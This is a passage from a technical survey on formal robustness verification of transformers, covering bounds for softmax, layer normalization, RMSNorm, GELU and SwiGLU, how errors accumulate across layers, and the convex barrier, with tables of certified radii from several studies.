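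The benefit in practice depended on the model. Wei and colleagues tested image classifiers with attention, trained to resist attacks. On a medium-sized MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 6/256 of its range, the best of their planes certified 46.0% of images, compared with 11.0% for the step-by-step lines. On a transformer trained on film reviews, the certified rates were 28.2% and 26.4% at the largest perturbation tested, and there was no difference at the two smallest.

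*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also bounds each weight as a single function of all the scores. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is highest at one corner of the score box and lowest at the opposite corner. GaLileo's upper plane passes through the highest point and its lower plane through the lowest. For each score, the plane's slope is the smaller of the softmax's steepness at that corner and its average steepness along the edge of the box. Because the method chooses the slopes one score at a time, the number of cases does not grow exponentially with sentence length.

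GaLileo certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as Shi and colleagues' verifier did, in about the same running time. On three-layer models trained on SST, however, its radii were at most 9% larger.

GaLileo's published formula is also not always sound. In the example, its upper plane for w₁ starts at 0.5761, where s₁ = 0.5 and the other two scores are −0.5. The plane falls by 0.1221 for each unit by which s₂ or s₃ rises. When all three scores equal 0.5, the upper bound is therefore 0.5761 − 0.2442 = 0.3319, which is below the actual weight of 1/3. The formula accounts only for the effect of raising each score alone, and raising both together lowers the weight by slightly less than the sum of the two slopes. The error here is only 0.0014, but a verifier that uses the formula unchanged can in principle report a false property as proved. The original code is not public, so it is unclear whether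 the experiments used the formula as printed.

### The exact maximum over a score box

A proof usually requires a bound on a particular weighted average, in which each value is multiplied by its effect on the margin, rather than bounds on the individual weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the extreme values of this average over the score box directly and exactly.

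The first part of their argument shows that a maximum always occurs at a corner of the box. Hold every score fixed except s₁, and write y for exp(s₁) and v₁ for the key's value. The output is then

(v₁y + A) / (y + D),

where D is the sum of the other exponentials and A is the same sum with each term multiplied by its value. The derivative with respect to y is (v₁D − A) / (y + D)². Its sign doesn't depend on y, so the output either rises throughout the interval, falls throughout it or stays constant. Moving s₁ to the better end of its interval never lowers the output. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner.

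With K keys there are 2ᴷ corners, which is too many to check for a long sentence. But the derivative is positive exactly when v₁ is greater than A/D, the weighted average of the other values, and this is the same as v₁ being greater than the output itself. At the maximum, every key whose value is above the output therefore has its highest score, and every key whose value is below the output has its lowest. After sorting the keys by value, the verifier only needs to decide how many of the top keys get their highest score. That leaves K + 1 candidates, which are easy to list for the three keys:

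| Keys with their highest score | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Value 1 | 0.364 |
| Values 1 and 0 | 0.267 |
| All three | 0 |

Running totals make it possible to evaluate all the candidates in one pass, so most of the computation is sorting, which takes time proportional to K log K. For 128 keys there are 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸ corners.

No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the values can give a tighter upper bound than 0.364, because the bound must hold everywhere in the box, including the corner where the output is 0.364.

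In a real transformer, the values vary too. Attention weights are never negative, so the verifier can replace each value's contribution with its worst case and still have a valid bound. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use CROWN to obtain the score intervals and these worst-case contributions, then solve each query's softmax exactly.

### Where the exact softmax helped

The method was tested on small image classifiers that cut each MNIST digit into patches, apply one attention layer to them, and end with a linear classifier. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified when every pixel could change by up to the radius.

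| Task | Radius | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Changing only CROWN's treatment of the softmax recovered most of the failed proofs for two digits at radius 0.03, so that treatment caused most of the failures there. For ten digits at the same radius, almost every proof still failed after the change.

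The method also certified few randomly generated attention problems. With 4 keys it certified 18.0% of 600 cases, compared with 12.8% for Wei and colleagues' log-sum-exp bounds. With 16 keys the figures were 0.7% and 0%, and with 32, 64 or 128 keys neither method certified anything. The uncertified outputs may still have been safe. At 32 keys, the worst margin that an attack could find averaged about 0.07, while the certified lower bound averaged −0.47. The score intervals in this test came from plain interval multiplication, and an exact softmax can't correct score intervals that are already too wide. Sequence length alone doesn't determine the certification rate, since the trained model with 49 patches had the highest rates in the table.

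The gains were smaller when a residual connection and a feed-forward layer followed the attention. For these models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed both CROWN's bound and their own, and kept the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, this raised the share of all test images certified at radius 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. On a similar MNIST model, using both bounds took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Almost all of the extra time was spent computing score and value bounds, and sorting took about 0.02% of the total.

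On one set of 24 small attention problems, the method certified 15, while a branch-and-bound verifier and a version of CROWN that optimises its slopes each certified 12. The method took about 0.03 seconds per problem, compared with 1.5 seconds for the CROWN version and 268 seconds for branch-and-bound. On an image model with a residual connection, at radius 0.03, the CROWN version certified more images, 41.0% compared with 33.7% for the method.

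### Whether the softmax is to blame

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say softmax attention is why transformers are still harder to verify than feed-forward networks. Ataei argues that the difficulty lies in the product of a varying query and the keys, "not in the softmax."

The two claims are about different difficulties. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi study how much precision existing verifiers lose, and their results for two digits show that the softmax can be the main reason a proof fails. Ataei studies how hard it is to compute the exact worst case. When the values are fixed and the scores vary in a box, sorting is enough to compute it, as Ataei also observes, but the problem is NP-hard when a query and a key vary in boxes. Ataei also proves that the softmax doesn't amplify changes in the scores. If no score changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most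 δ, however many keys there are.

A step can therefore be easy to bound exactly and still cause large losses in verifiers that bound it badly. The evidence on how much of the total loss this step causes mostly favours Ataei. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured the sources of error on very small examples. With one query, switching from the log-sum-exp bounds to the exact softmax improved the certified bound by 0.048. A gap of 0.205 remained, of which 0.157 came from the bounds on the values and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. With two queries and a residual connection, the switch improved the bound by 0.168 and left a gap of 0.379.

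Work on text models supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues improved results on six-layer transformers by using better bounds on products, and kept the old softmax steps. Huang and colleagues' method also concentrates on products, and one of its authors is Dennis Wei, the first author of the 2023 softmax bounds. Ataei estimated how much each operation in GPT-2 small loosens the bounds that linear methods give on the nonlinear part of a block's response. The activation function and the products of attention weights with values accounted for 79% to 92% of the total looseness.

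### What a score box leaves out

An exact softmax can still give a loose bound because the real scores may never reach the worst corner of the box. Suppose the first and third keys in the example are identical vectors. Their scores are then always equal, so w₁ = w₃ and the output is always 0. The score box still includes points where the two scores differ, so the best bound it allows is still 0.364.

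A similar loss occurs when a key's score and value depend on the same token. Suppose one key has a score and value both fixed at 0, and another has a score s between −0.5 and 0.5 and a value of 1 − s, so its value falls as its score rises. The largest possible output is 0.57, at s = −0.5. A verifier that bounds the weight and value separately multiplies the highest weight, 0.62, by the highest value, 1.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.93.

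If the score and the value could vary independently within the same ranges, 0.93 would be the true maximum. A sound method that uses only these ranges can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to return at least 0.93 in both. Ataei uses a pair of cases like this to prove that a tighter bound requires tracking how scores and values vary together.

The same applies across queries. Each query's worst case may require a different input, but adding up the separate bounds assumes that one input can produce them all. In the two-query example, this assumption accounted for 0.151 of the remaining 0.379 gap.

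A verifier can keep some of these connections by writing all the weights in terms of the same unknowns. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) does this for the softmax in neural controllers, again starting from log-sum-exp. When the verifier subtracts one weight from another, it bounds the difference over the pairs of values that can occur together, instead of combining the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other.

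## Layer normalization: dividing by a spread that also varies

The softmax divides by a total that depends on its inputs, but every attention weight still lies between 0 and 1. Layer normalization also divides by a quantity that depends on its inputs, and this quantity can come close to zero. For a vector x with d entries, the steps are:

| Step | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d | linear |
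| Centring | yₖ = xₖ − μ | linear |
| Squares | yₖ² | nonlinear in one variable |
| Variance | v = (y₁² + … + y_d²) / d | linear in the squares |
| Square root | σ = √(v + τ) | nonlinear in one variable |
| Reciprocal | 1/σ | nonlinear in one variable |
| Product | yₖ · (1/σ) | nonlinear in two variables |
| Scale and shift | gₖ yₖ/σ + cₖ | linear |

The constant τ, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero.

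For a vector with two entries, a between 2 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, centring gives (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2. The squares are equal, so, ignoring the tiny τ, σ is also (a − b)/2 and the normalized first entry is always 1. A verifier that stores the numerator and denominator only as separate intervals has [0.5, 1.5] for each, so it bounds the result within [0.33, 3].

Even this assumes that the verifier centred the vector exactly. With plain intervals, the mean lies in [1, 2] and *a* minus the mean lies in [0, 2]. The variance then lies in [0, 4], and the upper bound on the normalized entry is 2/√τ, or about 632. LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, a library with computer-checked proofs that its intervals contain the true values, includes a warning about this loss of precision. Its bounds on layer normalization are sound but loose, because the subtraction ignores the mean's dependence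 on the entries.

### When the lower bound on the spread collapses

Layer normalization itself can also be steep. If a and b can each take any value in [0, 1], the normalized first entry jumps from about −1 to about 1 as a overtakes b. Its slope at the crossing, with respect to (a − b)/2, is 1/√τ, which is about 316 for τ = 10⁻⁵ and a million for τ = 10⁻¹². A wide bound is correct in this case because small changes in the inputs can reverse the result.

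The spread of a vector with many entries is much harder to reduce to zero. Suppose a vector has 768 entries, the width of GPT-2 small, with half equal to 1 and half to −1. Its Euclidean norm is √768 ≈ 27.7 and its standard deviation is 1. The standard deviation is the norm of the centred vector divided by √768, so if the vector moves by up to 2 in Euclidean distance, the standard deviation changes by at most 2/27.7 = 0.072 and stays at or above 0.928.

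A verifier that treats the squares one at a time can miss this. An entry that starts at 1 can range from about −1 to about 3, which includes zero. Shi and colleagues bound a square from below by a tangent line, and when the range includes zero they use the horizontal line at zero. Here this happens for every entry, so the lower bound on the variance is 0. The denominator could then be as small as √τ, which raises the bound on a normalized entry to about 950, while the true maximum is about 3.

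A different tangent would avoid most of this loss. For an entry that starts at 1, the tangent at 1 is 2y − 1. Summing such tangents over all entries and using the limit on total movement gives a lower bound of 0.856 on the variance, close to the true minimum of 0.861. But 2y − 1 is negative when y is below 1/2, and Shi and colleagues allow only lines that stay non-negative over the entry's range, because the next step is a square root.

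The upper bound is also loose. Ataei calculates how loose it is for a vector that may move by up to ρ in Euclidean distance. The part of the variance that is quadratic in the movement is the squared length of the centred movement divided by d, so it is at most ρ²/d. If a verifier bounds each square separately, it allows every centred entry to move by its maximum, ρ√(1 − 1/d), at the same time. The d squares then add up to (d − 1)ρ², so the bound is (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is too large by a factor of d − 1, or 767 in GPT-2 small.

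In the example, the quadratic part is at most 4/768 = 0.005, while the separate bounds allow 3.99. With the linear part included, the separate bounds give an upper limit of 5.14 on the variance, whose true maximum is 1.15. Ataei derives the factor from a general theorem about bounding operations one at a time, and choosing better slopes doesn't remove it.

### Removing the variance

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training transformers whose normalization subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale and shift but does not divide by the standard deviation. They also trained standard models for comparison. The table gives average Euclidean radii for one perturbed word, and the average distance to the nearest word that changes the label when substituted.

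| Model | Normalization | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.384 |
| Yelp, 1 layer | No variance | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.507 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | No variance | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0 | 0.013 | 15.630 |
| SST, 1 layer | No variance | 83.2 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
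| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5 | 0.003 | 15.649 |
| SST, 2 layers | No variance | 83.5 | 0.315 | 0.628 |

On the one-layer Yelp model, removing the variance made the certified radius 25 times as large. The nearest label-changing word was also about 15 times further away in the standard model, so the certified radius grew even more as a share of that distance, from about 0.1% to 48%. Some of this difference could come from the models themselves, since they learned different weights and the standard model's true radius is unknown.

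Models with no normalization had certified radii similar to those of models whose normalization left out the variance. For example, the one-layer Yelp model with no normalization had a radius of 0.447. We would expect this if the division causes the trouble, because centring is linear and a verifier that uses linear bounds loses no precision on it.

Removing the variance had little effect on accuracy in these small models, but the division also limits the size of the input to self-attention, which nothing else in the architecture does. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* found that the sensitivity of self-attention to small changes is directly related to the size of its input.

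### Verifiers that keep the division

A verifier can also use what it knows about the result. Ignoring τ, the normalized entries before the learned scale and shift always add up to 0, and their squares add up to d. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 entries must add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Hence

z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |z| ≤ √(d − 1).

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to tighten bounds after each normalization. The limit holds however loose the earlier bounds were. In the two-entry example, it lowers the upper bound from 3 to 1, the exact value. In GPT-2 small, the limit is 27.7, which is far tighter than the bound of 950 in the 768-entry example but still about nine times the true maximum. The limit does not shrink with the perturbation, so it keeps bounds from growing extremely large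 but does not make them precise.

The position of the normalization matters too. BERT-tiny, a small language model, normalizes after attention, so the scores in its first block are exact quadratic functions of the perturbed vectors. GPT-2 normalizes first, which introduces an approximation error before the verifier reaches the scores. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether the token with the largest attention weight stays the same when every input entry may change by up to 0.001. In GPT-2 small's first block, they certified 70.2% of cases, compared with 43.5% for CROWN. Attacks failed to change the token in 72.7% of cases, so the error from the first normalization left few cases unresolved at this perturbation size.

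In the second block they certified 47.9%, while attacks failed in 78.1%. They attribute this gap mainly to discarding some directions in which the input can vary. Their results beyond the first block also depend on an error estimate that they obtained by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. If the true error is larger, a certificate could be invalid, so these results are weaker evidence than a full proof.

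Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested small vision transformers in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. They list squares, square roots and divisions among the models' operations. The softmax needs neither squares nor square roots, which suggests that these models still divide by a spread. Their method, GenBaB, splits the range of an uncertain quantity and bounds each part separately. They trained the models to resist attacks, let each pixel change by 1/255 of its range, and excluded images that plain CROWN could already verify or on which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method verified.

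| Layers, heads | Images | DeepT | Linear bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting any nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting the ReLUs alone produced nearly all the gain, so loose bounds on the division didn't prevent most proofs on these models. The result is compatible with the text experiments because the perturbations were tiny and the networks had at most two layers. A small perturbation leaves most centred entries on one side of zero, where a tangent still gives a useful lower bound on the square.

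### RMSNorm

Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the vector without first subtracting the mean. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the denominator is never smaller than the standard deviation. When the mean is far from zero, the denominator is too, even if the spread is small.

In the two-entry example, the first entry after RMSNorm actually ranges from 1.26 to 1.41. Separate intervals give [0.89, 2.12], which is narrower than the [0.33, 3] for layer normalization. RMSNorm also doesn't subtract the mean, a step in which plain intervals lose precision.

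Linear bounds handle subtraction of the mean exactly, so omitting it, as RMSNorm does, doesn't by itself make them tighter. When a vector's entries already average zero, RMSNorm and layer normalization divide by the same number. If every entry's range includes zero, the horizontal lines below the squares again reduce the lower bound on the denominator to √τ. The quadratic error calculation changes only slightly. Without centring, each entry can move by the full ρ, so the overstatement is a factor of d (768 for a vector as wide as GPT-2 small's) instead of d − 1. RMSNorm is therefore easier to bound than layer normalization when the mean is far from zero, and about as hard otherwise.

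### GELU and SwiGLU

Many transformers also replace the ReLU in their feed-forward layers with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, and it dips to about −0.17 in between. Because it depends on one variable, a verifier can enclose it between two lines, as it does for a ReLU. But no finite set of linear pieces matches the curve exactly, so splitting the input range reduces the error without eliminating it.

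LeanCert's bound on GELU is loose because it uses the common formula containing a hyperbolic tangent and assumes only that the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1. For an input between 1 and 1.1, this gives an output between 0 and 1.1, while the true range is about 0.84 to 0.95.

Shi, Jin and colleagues extended CROWN's lines to GELU and tested them on image classifiers with four layers and no attention. Of 100 images chosen the same way as before, they verified 44 on the narrowest network and 27 on the widest using optimised lines. Splitting raised these numbers to 82 and 39.

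SwiGLU, which is common in current language models, has a further difficulty. Each hidden unit computes two linear functions of the token vector, u and v, and outputs

u · sigmoid(u) · v.

The first part, u · sigmoid(u), is a smooth curve much like GELU. Multiplying it by v gives a product of two varying quantities, which needs the same planes as a query multiplied by a key. If u and v both lie in [−1, 1], the first part lies between −0.27 and 0.73, and interval multiplication bounds the output within [−0.73, 0.73]. If u and v are equal, the output is u² · sigmoid(u), which is never negative.

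SwiGLU adds one such product per hidden unit and token. In Shi and colleagues' 2020 models, that would be far fewer products than computing the attention scores requires. But both factors vary whenever the token's vector does, even in the first layer.

Results on LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step, suggest that such products are hard to verify. LSTMs multiply a sigmoid of one quantity by another. On two LSTMs trained on small colour images, GenBaB verified only 20 of 100 images for one and 14 of 100 for the other. But these networks repeat the multiplication at every step, so the figures don't directly predict how a feed-forward layer with SwiGLU would behave.

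### What certificates for simplified models prove

Several of the best results on text are for models whose layer normalization omits the division. Liu and colleagues also left the variance out of normalization in their eight standard transformers, including the six-layer models on which their method gained most. These certificates are valid for the models tested, but they don't carry over to a pretrained model with ordinary layer normalization, because removing the division changes every later value and the model would need retraining.

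Ataei kept GPT-2's weights but, when certifying single attention heads, placed the perturbations after the normalization, so the certificates cover changes to the vectors that a head reads. To cover a change to the input text, a verifier would also have to bound how far the change can move those vectors, which requires bounding the normalization. Ataei also holds the scale of the final normalization fixed when interpreting a head's output as a contribution to the difference in score between two possible next words. In the real model, a perturbation that changes the head's output can change this scale too.

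The verifier can avoid the division in the final normalization without freezing anything. The difference between two next-word scores has the form L/σ + k, where L is a linear function of the vector before normalization and k is a constant from the learned shift. Since σ is positive, the difference is positive exactly when L + kσ is positive. The verifier then needs to bound only σ, which is a convex function, and it needs no bound on σ if k is zero. This doesn't work for earlier normalizations, because later layers use the normalized values themselves and not just the sign of one difference.

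## How errors accumulate across operations and layers

Every relaxation described so far starts from intervals for its inputs. In a transformer those intervals come from earlier relaxations, so a loose bound at one step loosens the next. Suppose a ReLU's input really lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A verifier using this range loses no precision. If earlier steps have widened the range to [−0.5, 2.5], the verifier has to use the triangle relaxation, whose upper edge allows an output of 1.25 for an input of 1. The next operation then starts from a wider interval too.

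The error a linear bound introduces depends on the operation. For inputs between −h and h, the table gives the smallest error that any linear upper bound can have at the centre of the range.

| h | ReLU | Exponential | Product of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.76 | 4 |

Doubling the range doubles the ReLU's error, but it quadruples the product's and more than quadruples the exponential's.

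As a toy example, suppose the true half-width of every quantity stays the same from layer to layer, but the verifier adds a product error at each layer, so the half-width it computes grows from h to h + h². After six layers, a starting half-width of 0.1 grows to 0.21, which may still be good enough for a proof, while a starting half-width of 0.5 grows to more than 26,000.

Ataei's measurements on single attention heads of GPT-2 small show a milder version of this growth. The output's true range grows in proportion to the perturbation radius. If CROWN's gap grew with the square of the radius, as the error of an isolated product does, then ten times the radius would make the gap ten times as large relative to that range. Growth was close to this with a fixed query, where raising the radius from 0.2% to 2% of a token's length raised the median relative gap from 2% to 26%. With a varying query,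 raising the radius from 0.1% to 1% raised the median relative gap from 8% to 217%, a factor of 26. This faster growth fits the feedback, because loose bounds on the products of queries and keys widen the score ranges from which the softmax bounds are computed.

### Every position depends on every other

In the feed-forward layers, the bound for one token involves only that token's vector. Attention makes each token's output depend on every token's input, which Shi and colleagues call *cross-position dependency*. Back-substitution through attention therefore needs a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. With n tokens and m steps in the network, the number of matrices is proportional to m²n².

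For a model of width 256 and a sentence of 32 tokens, linking one step to an earlier one takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 matrices with 65,536 entries each. That is 67 million coefficients for the lower bounds and the same number for the upper bounds. With 1,000 tokens, each set of bounds would need about 65 billion.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by propagating bounds forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. Before attention, each entry of the queries, keys and values has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. The verifier carries these bounds through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum, and stores the resulting linear bounds for each attention output. To bound a later quantity, it substitutes backwards to the nearest attention output and inserts the stored bounds, which gives a bound directly in terms of the input.

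Between attention layers, no position depends on another, so the backward part needs one matrix per position instead of one per pair, which reduces the total to about m²n matrices. However, the matrices in the forward part grow with the number of perturbed words. If every word may change, their memory use again grows with the square of the sentence length.

Working forwards also loses precision, because the verifier fixes a lower and an upper function for each quantity before it reaches the later layers that combine them. If a later layer subtracts one quantity from another, the verifier must combine the upper function of one with the lower function of the other, even if both contain the same uncertain term. Each linear layer multiplies the gaps between upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of its weights, so the gaps add up and cannot cancel. Back-substitution keeps the signs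 of the weights, which lets terms cancel.

On a reduced SST model, full back-substitution and the mixed scheme both gave an average certified Euclidean radius of 0.439, while working forwards throughout gave 0.366.

### Certified radii by depth

Shi and colleagues' 2020 results show how quickly the bounds deteriorated with depth. The table gives average Euclidean radii for one perturbed word in models whose normalization omits the division.

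| Dataset | Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word | Linear radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
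| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

With interval bounds, each added layer shrank the certified radius by a factor of between 300 and 1,400. The radius shrank far less with linear bounds, but on Yelp it still fell by 85% between one layer and three. Letting two words vary roughly halved the Yelp radii, to 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers, although those tests used shorter sentences.

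The distance to the nearest label-changing word stayed almost the same, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the verifier. But a perturbed embedding need not correspond to any word, so the deeper models could have counterexamples that lie between words, where the search couldn't find them. Each average also covers only ten sentences.

The trained weights also affect how steeply the certified radius falls as layers are added. In the Yelp models that Huang and colleagues trained for their 2026 comparison, the radius that Shi and colleagues' planes certified with three layers was 42% of the radius with one. In the 2020 models, it was 15%.

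The feedback between operations would also explain why Liu and colleagues' tighter planes for products helped most on their six-layer models, since a slightly tighter early bound narrows the intervals for every later operation. Computation time also grew with depth. With the fixed planes, finding a certified radius on SST took about 190 times as long for six layers as for one, and with optimised planes it took about 170 times as long.

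A smaller test in the same work measured how errors from two operations combine. On a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, optimising the product planes improved the certified margin by an average of 0.46%. Replacing the old softmax steps with Wei and colleagues' log-sum-exp bounds improved it by 1.18%, and doing both improved it by 1.61%. This is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two errors barely amplified each other at that radius. The softmax also mattered more than the products in this test, contrary to most evidence from other tests.

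Methods that keep more of the dependence between quantities have a different problem, which is that their expressions can grow rapidly with depth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write each quantity as a polynomial in shared unknowns, which can represent the products of queries and keys exactly. But multiplying two 65-term expressions can give 4,225 terms, and multiplying two of those results can give almost 18 million. The researchers report that this growth stops layer-by-layer propagation after one layer.

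Their workaround replaces all the blocks before the one of interest with a single linear function, fitted at the unperturbed input, plus an error term. This stops the number of terms from growing with depth, but the result still depends on the size of the error term. On a small four-layer model, the error bound they could prove was at least 75 times the error they estimated by sampling. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases using the sampled estimate, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. Attacks failed in 90.9% of cases.

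### The convex barrier

Bounding each operation separately loses precision, even when the interval for every operation is exact. In the small network from the first section, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ each range over exactly [−2, 2], and y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) never exceeds 2. Back-substitution gave an upper bound of 3, and no other choice of lines can lower it.

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a and b both equal 1. The ReLU's graph contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so any convex region that contains the graph also contains the line segment between them, which passes through (1, 1.5). A verifier that gives each ReLU its own convex region must therefore allow both outputs to be 1.5, for a total of 3. Solving the resulting optimisation problem exactly wouldn't help, because the point with y = 3 satisfies all of its constraints.

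Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) described this limit for ReLU networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. A verifier can get below it only by bounding several neurons jointly or splitting the input into cases. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's exact softmax has a similar limit, since no method that uses only the score intervals can improve on it.

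### A sum of maxima instead of one maximum

Ataei proved a counterpart of the barrier for curved operations. It concerns the *remainder* of a computation, which is what is left after subtracting the best linear approximation at the unperturbed input. A verifier can handle the linear part exactly, so to certify several blocks it only has to bound remainders of this kind.

For a small example, let x and y be perturbations with x² + y² ≤ 1, and let the remainder be

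f = x² + y² + (x + y)².

A verifier that treats the three squares separately has to allow each its own maximum:

| Term | Largest value in the disc | Value at x = y = 1/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1/2 |
| y² | 1 | 1/2 |
| (x + y)² | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The true maximum of f is 3, in the last column. The three separate maxima add up to 4, but no single point reaches them all.

The same numbers come from the matrix that represents f. Multiplying out gives f = 2x² + 2xy + 2y², which corresponds to

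M = [2 1; 1 2].

The largest value of f on the unit disc is 3, M's largest eigenvalue. The separate maxima add up to 4, which is M's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, 3 + 1, so adding the separate bounds counts the full curvature along both eigenvectors, even though a single perturbation can point in only one direction.

For a sum of positively weighted squares over a ball of radius ρ, the true maximum is ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, but bounding each square separately gives at least ρ² times the trace. Shrinking the ball doesn't change the ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue, which Ataei calls the *effective rank*. It equals 1 when all the curvature lies in one direction and can be as large as the number of dimensions. For x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² in the unit ball, the true maximum is 1 and the separate bounds add up to 100. The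 factor of 767 for layer normalization in GPT-2 small arises in the same way.

Choosing better slopes can't remove this loss. In the example, x ranges over [−1, 1], so any line above x² must be at least 1 at both ends. A line's value at the centre is the average of its values at the two ends, whatever its slope, so it is at least 1 there too. By the same argument, the line for y² is at least 1 at its centre, and the line for (x + y)² is at least 2. The unperturbed input lies at the centre of all three ranges, so the combined bound is at least 4 there, even though f is 0.

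The general theorem applies this argument to every operation. For each one, it averages the remainder at two opposite corners of the input box, takes the largest average over all such pairs, and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Any bound built from separate linear bounds is at least the sum of these values. For a product of two quantities that can vary by up to p and q from their centres, the value is pq times the absolute value of the product's coefficient, which is the same error at the centre that no choice of planes around a product could avoid.

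In a network with several layers, the slopes chosen in later layers change these coefficients. Ataei shows that this doesn't affect the leading part of the loss at small radii, provided the slopes approach the operations' true derivatives as the radius shrinks. Consistent with this, in his experiments on single heads, running CROWN's slope optimisation for 20 to 500 steps changed its median gap, relative to that of his conic certificate, by less than 0.1%.

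The theorem sets a minimum for the loss, but a verifier's loss can be well above that minimum, especially in a deep model where intervals have already widened. Better planes can remove the excess, so Liu and colleagues' gains from optimised planes are compatible with the theorem.

### The test on GPT-2 blocks

Ataei tested how well the theorem predicts how loose CROWN's bounds are on a trained model, GPT-2 small. One token at the input of a block could move within a radius of 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.2% of its length. CROWN bounded the block's remainder in the direction to which one attention head in the next block was most sensitive. The test covered four pairs of neighbouring blocks, twelve heads and three radii, except for the first pair at the largest radius, which gave 132 cases.

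The predicted looseness is the sum of the separate maxima divided by the joint maximum of the remainder's quadratic part. Computing it requires only derivatives at the unperturbed input. The measured looseness is CROWN's bound divided by the largest remainder a search found.

Across all 132 cases, the predicted looseness had a median of 140 and ranged from 33 to 722. The effective rank accounts for a factor of about 11. Another factor of about 14 arises because separate bounds don't let terms of opposite sign cancel, and because they let both factors of a product reach their limits at once even when each limit requires a different perturbation.

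The prediction ranked the 96 cases at the two smaller radii almost exactly in order of measured looseness, with a rank correlation of 0.98. CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times the predicted sum. Some of that excess comes from the feedback between operations, because CROWN's intervals after attention were wider than those used in the prediction. When Ataei recomputed the sum with CROWN's own intervals and operations, the ratio fell to between 1.11 and 1.54.

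The quadratic approximation was accurate at these two radii, where the largest remainder found was within 1.5% of the predicted joint maximum. The rank correlation fell to 0.90 when the largest radius was included. The test is therefore weak evidence about the larger perturbations that a useful certificate for text might have to cover. It also involved one perturbed token and one block at a time, so it didn't measure how the losses of successive blocks combine.

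The bound is loose by a factor of 140 only on the remainder, not on the model's whole response. If the true remainder is 0.1% of the linear part, a bound 140 times too large adds about 14% to the total. The remainder's share grows in proportion to the radius, so at ten times the radius the same factor would add 140%.

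## Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra: what program analysis learned about storing sets of values

Much of the looseness in a verifier's bounds comes from losing information about how quantities depend on each other. How much of this information a verifier can keep depends on the shape it uses to store sets of values. Researchers who prove properties of ordinary programs have studied this choice since the 1970s, and neural network verifiers now use several of the same shapes.

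### Running a program on sets

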